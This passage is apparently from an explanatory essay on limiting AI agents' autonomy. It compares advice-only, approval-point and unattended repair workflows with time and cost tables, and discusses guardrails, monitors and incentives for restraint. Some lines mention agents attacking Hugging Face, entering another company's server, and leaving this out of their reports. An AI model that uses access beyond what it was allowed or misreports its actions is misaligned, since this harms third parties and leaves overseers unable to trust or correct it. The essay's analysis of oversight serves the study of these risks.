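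By late 2026, LawZero had published the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the argument in July, in a paper by a team Bengio led. The paper offers a framework for a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Neither publication includes a test of a working guardrail on agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The argument holds only if its assumptions are true, and tests would still have to show how accurately a trained system judges real actions.

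Scientist AI could help with open-ended work by proposing hypotheses or estimating which repair is most likely to succeed, but someone else would have to carry out the work. Bengio also hopes to use Scientist AI later as a basis for safe agents, so he doesn't expect advice and guardrails to meet every need.

### Newport's three alternatives

Newport blames rogue behavior on agents getting their plans mainly from language models. He points to three powerful systems that nobody fears will go rogue.

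DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. It learned to do this from shapes that scientists had already measured. It doesn't make plans, and it can't decide which protein is worth studying or arrange an experiment.

Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. One part of the system predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's moves. A language model then writes messages to suit those moves, but it doesn't choose them.

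Tesla's driving software uses neural networks to interpret camera images and control the car, while a person chooses the destination. It repeatedly observes the road, acts and observes the result, much as an agent does. But it can act only by controlling the car, so it can't look for a password or write to a stranger.

These systems are good evidence that AI can be very capable in a narrow domain without overstepping, but weaker evidence that the same methods could replace agents. Cicero's planner can compare moves because Diplomacy has fixed rules and a limited set of legal moves. Someone repairing a large program can edit any line, install other software or ask a colleague what a function was for. No rulebook gives the consequences of these actions, so a planner like Cicero's would need a reliable way to predict them.

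Newport suspects that companies neglect these methods because their business depends on large language models. A commenter on his article replied that Alphabet owns AlphaFold's developer and that Elon Musk owns both Tesla and SpaceXAI. Those companies could easily borrow the methods if they were the best way to plan. This makes Newport's commercial explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the methods would fail. Developers could still copy part of Cicero's design by having a language model propose actions and a separate system make the final choice.

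### One repair at three levels of autonomy

Suppose the booking website runs on a program of 500,000 lines, which occasionally sells the same room twice. Finding and repairing the fault takes 300 steps, and the model needs a minute for each. The developer can use it in three ways:

- **Advice only.** The model suggests each step. The developer spends four minutes carrying it out and reporting the result.
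- **Approval at set points.** The agent works on a copy of the program and stops six times for a 20-minute review.
- **Unattended.** The agent works until it has finished, and the developer spends half an hour checking the result.

| | Advice only | Approval at six points | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's time | 20 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Total time | 25 hours | 7 hours | 5.5 hours |
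| Total time with a model ten times as fast | 20.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 1 hour |

Moving from advice to approval saves 18 hours of the developer's time, while moving from approval to unattended work saves only another hour and a half. But a faster model makes the unattended run 5.5 times as fast and the advice-only repair only about 1.2 times as fast, which illustrates Branwen's economic argument.

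If the model only gives advice, the developer carries out the steps instead of the harness. If the model suggests getting into a server that has rejected its login, nothing happens unless the developer does it. The developer also learns how the program works, which will help with the next fault. But after two hundred suggestions, a tired developer may carry out steps without thinking about them, which would remove most of the protection.

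Approval at set points gives up some of this protection. If reviews come every 50 steps and the agent breaks a rule just after one, nobody will notice for most of an hour. It is safer to require approval before certain kinds of action, such as using a new login, deleting data or changing the live website. The agent can then read files and test repairs on its copy without interruption. It can also ask the reviewer for advice when it gets stuck, which seemed to help in the office tests.

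If the developer is away and each of the six approval requests waits two hours for an answer, the repair takes 19 hours instead of seven. Most of the delay then comes from waiting, so a colleague on call could save more time than cutting the number of reviews.

A developer can start 20 unattended runs at once and let them finish overnight, but gives up the chance to stop a bad decision before it has consequences. A check at the end can find a faulty repair but may miss that the agent entered another company's server along the way, especially if the agent's report leaves this out.

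### Would restraint last?

The argument that less agentic AI wouldn't be built is mostly about incentives. Bengio told *Fortune* (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". *If Anyone Builds It* says that companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes a recent surge of interest in agents and cites a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI. But interest in agents doesn't imply demand for unattended work, since it can include interest in agents that ask for approval.

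OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is more direct evidence. Its staff let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert in June, and the company resumed its evaluations within days of the outage in July. If a company with a safety team and strong reasons to be careful did this, others probably will too.

Even keen users don't always want less supervision. Anthropic's own employees complained that Claude Mythos Preview didn't wait for them when it should have. Agents also still need human help with many tasks, and leaving one alone saves little time if it gets stuck or does the wrong thing. This need for help will weaken as a reason for supervision as agents improve.

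Drexler argues that another reason to expect some restraint is that strategic decisions usually leave time to consider the options. He contrasts them with missile defence and financial trading, where a moment's delay can be decisive and speed forces people to hand over control. Decisions about new access or live data often leave time too. For example, a hotel can usually wait until morning for a repair that needs its password.

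Owners have less reason to keep restricting an agent when other people pay for its mistakes. In the repair example, letting the agent work without reviews saves the owner 1.5 hours of a developer's time, or $150 at $100 an hour. Suppose reviews would prevent damage in one run in 200. Skipping them then saves the owner money on average unless the damage in such a run averages more than $30,000. If the partner hotel and its guests bear two-thirds of the damage, that threshold rises to $90,000. Making owners liable for all the damage would bring it back to $30,000.

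Automatic oversight may stay in use longer than human approval because it causes much less delay. A guardrail that takes one second per step would add only five minutes to the 300-step repair, so a competitor would gain little by leaving it out. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model is a similar compromise. Accuracy is the weak point, because frequent false alarms would give users a reason to switch the monitor off.

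Karnofsky allowed for people to skip particular reviews once experience had shown that the process worked, at least when a tool gathers data. That is sensible, but it takes more experience than people may expect. If 300 reviewed runs pass without a problem, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about 1%, and lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. The runs would also need to be as long and difficult as those the agent will later do alone.

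Agent developers could publish how often users turn approvals off, and whether they turn them back on after something goes wrong. This would show how stable limits on agents' autonomy are in practice.
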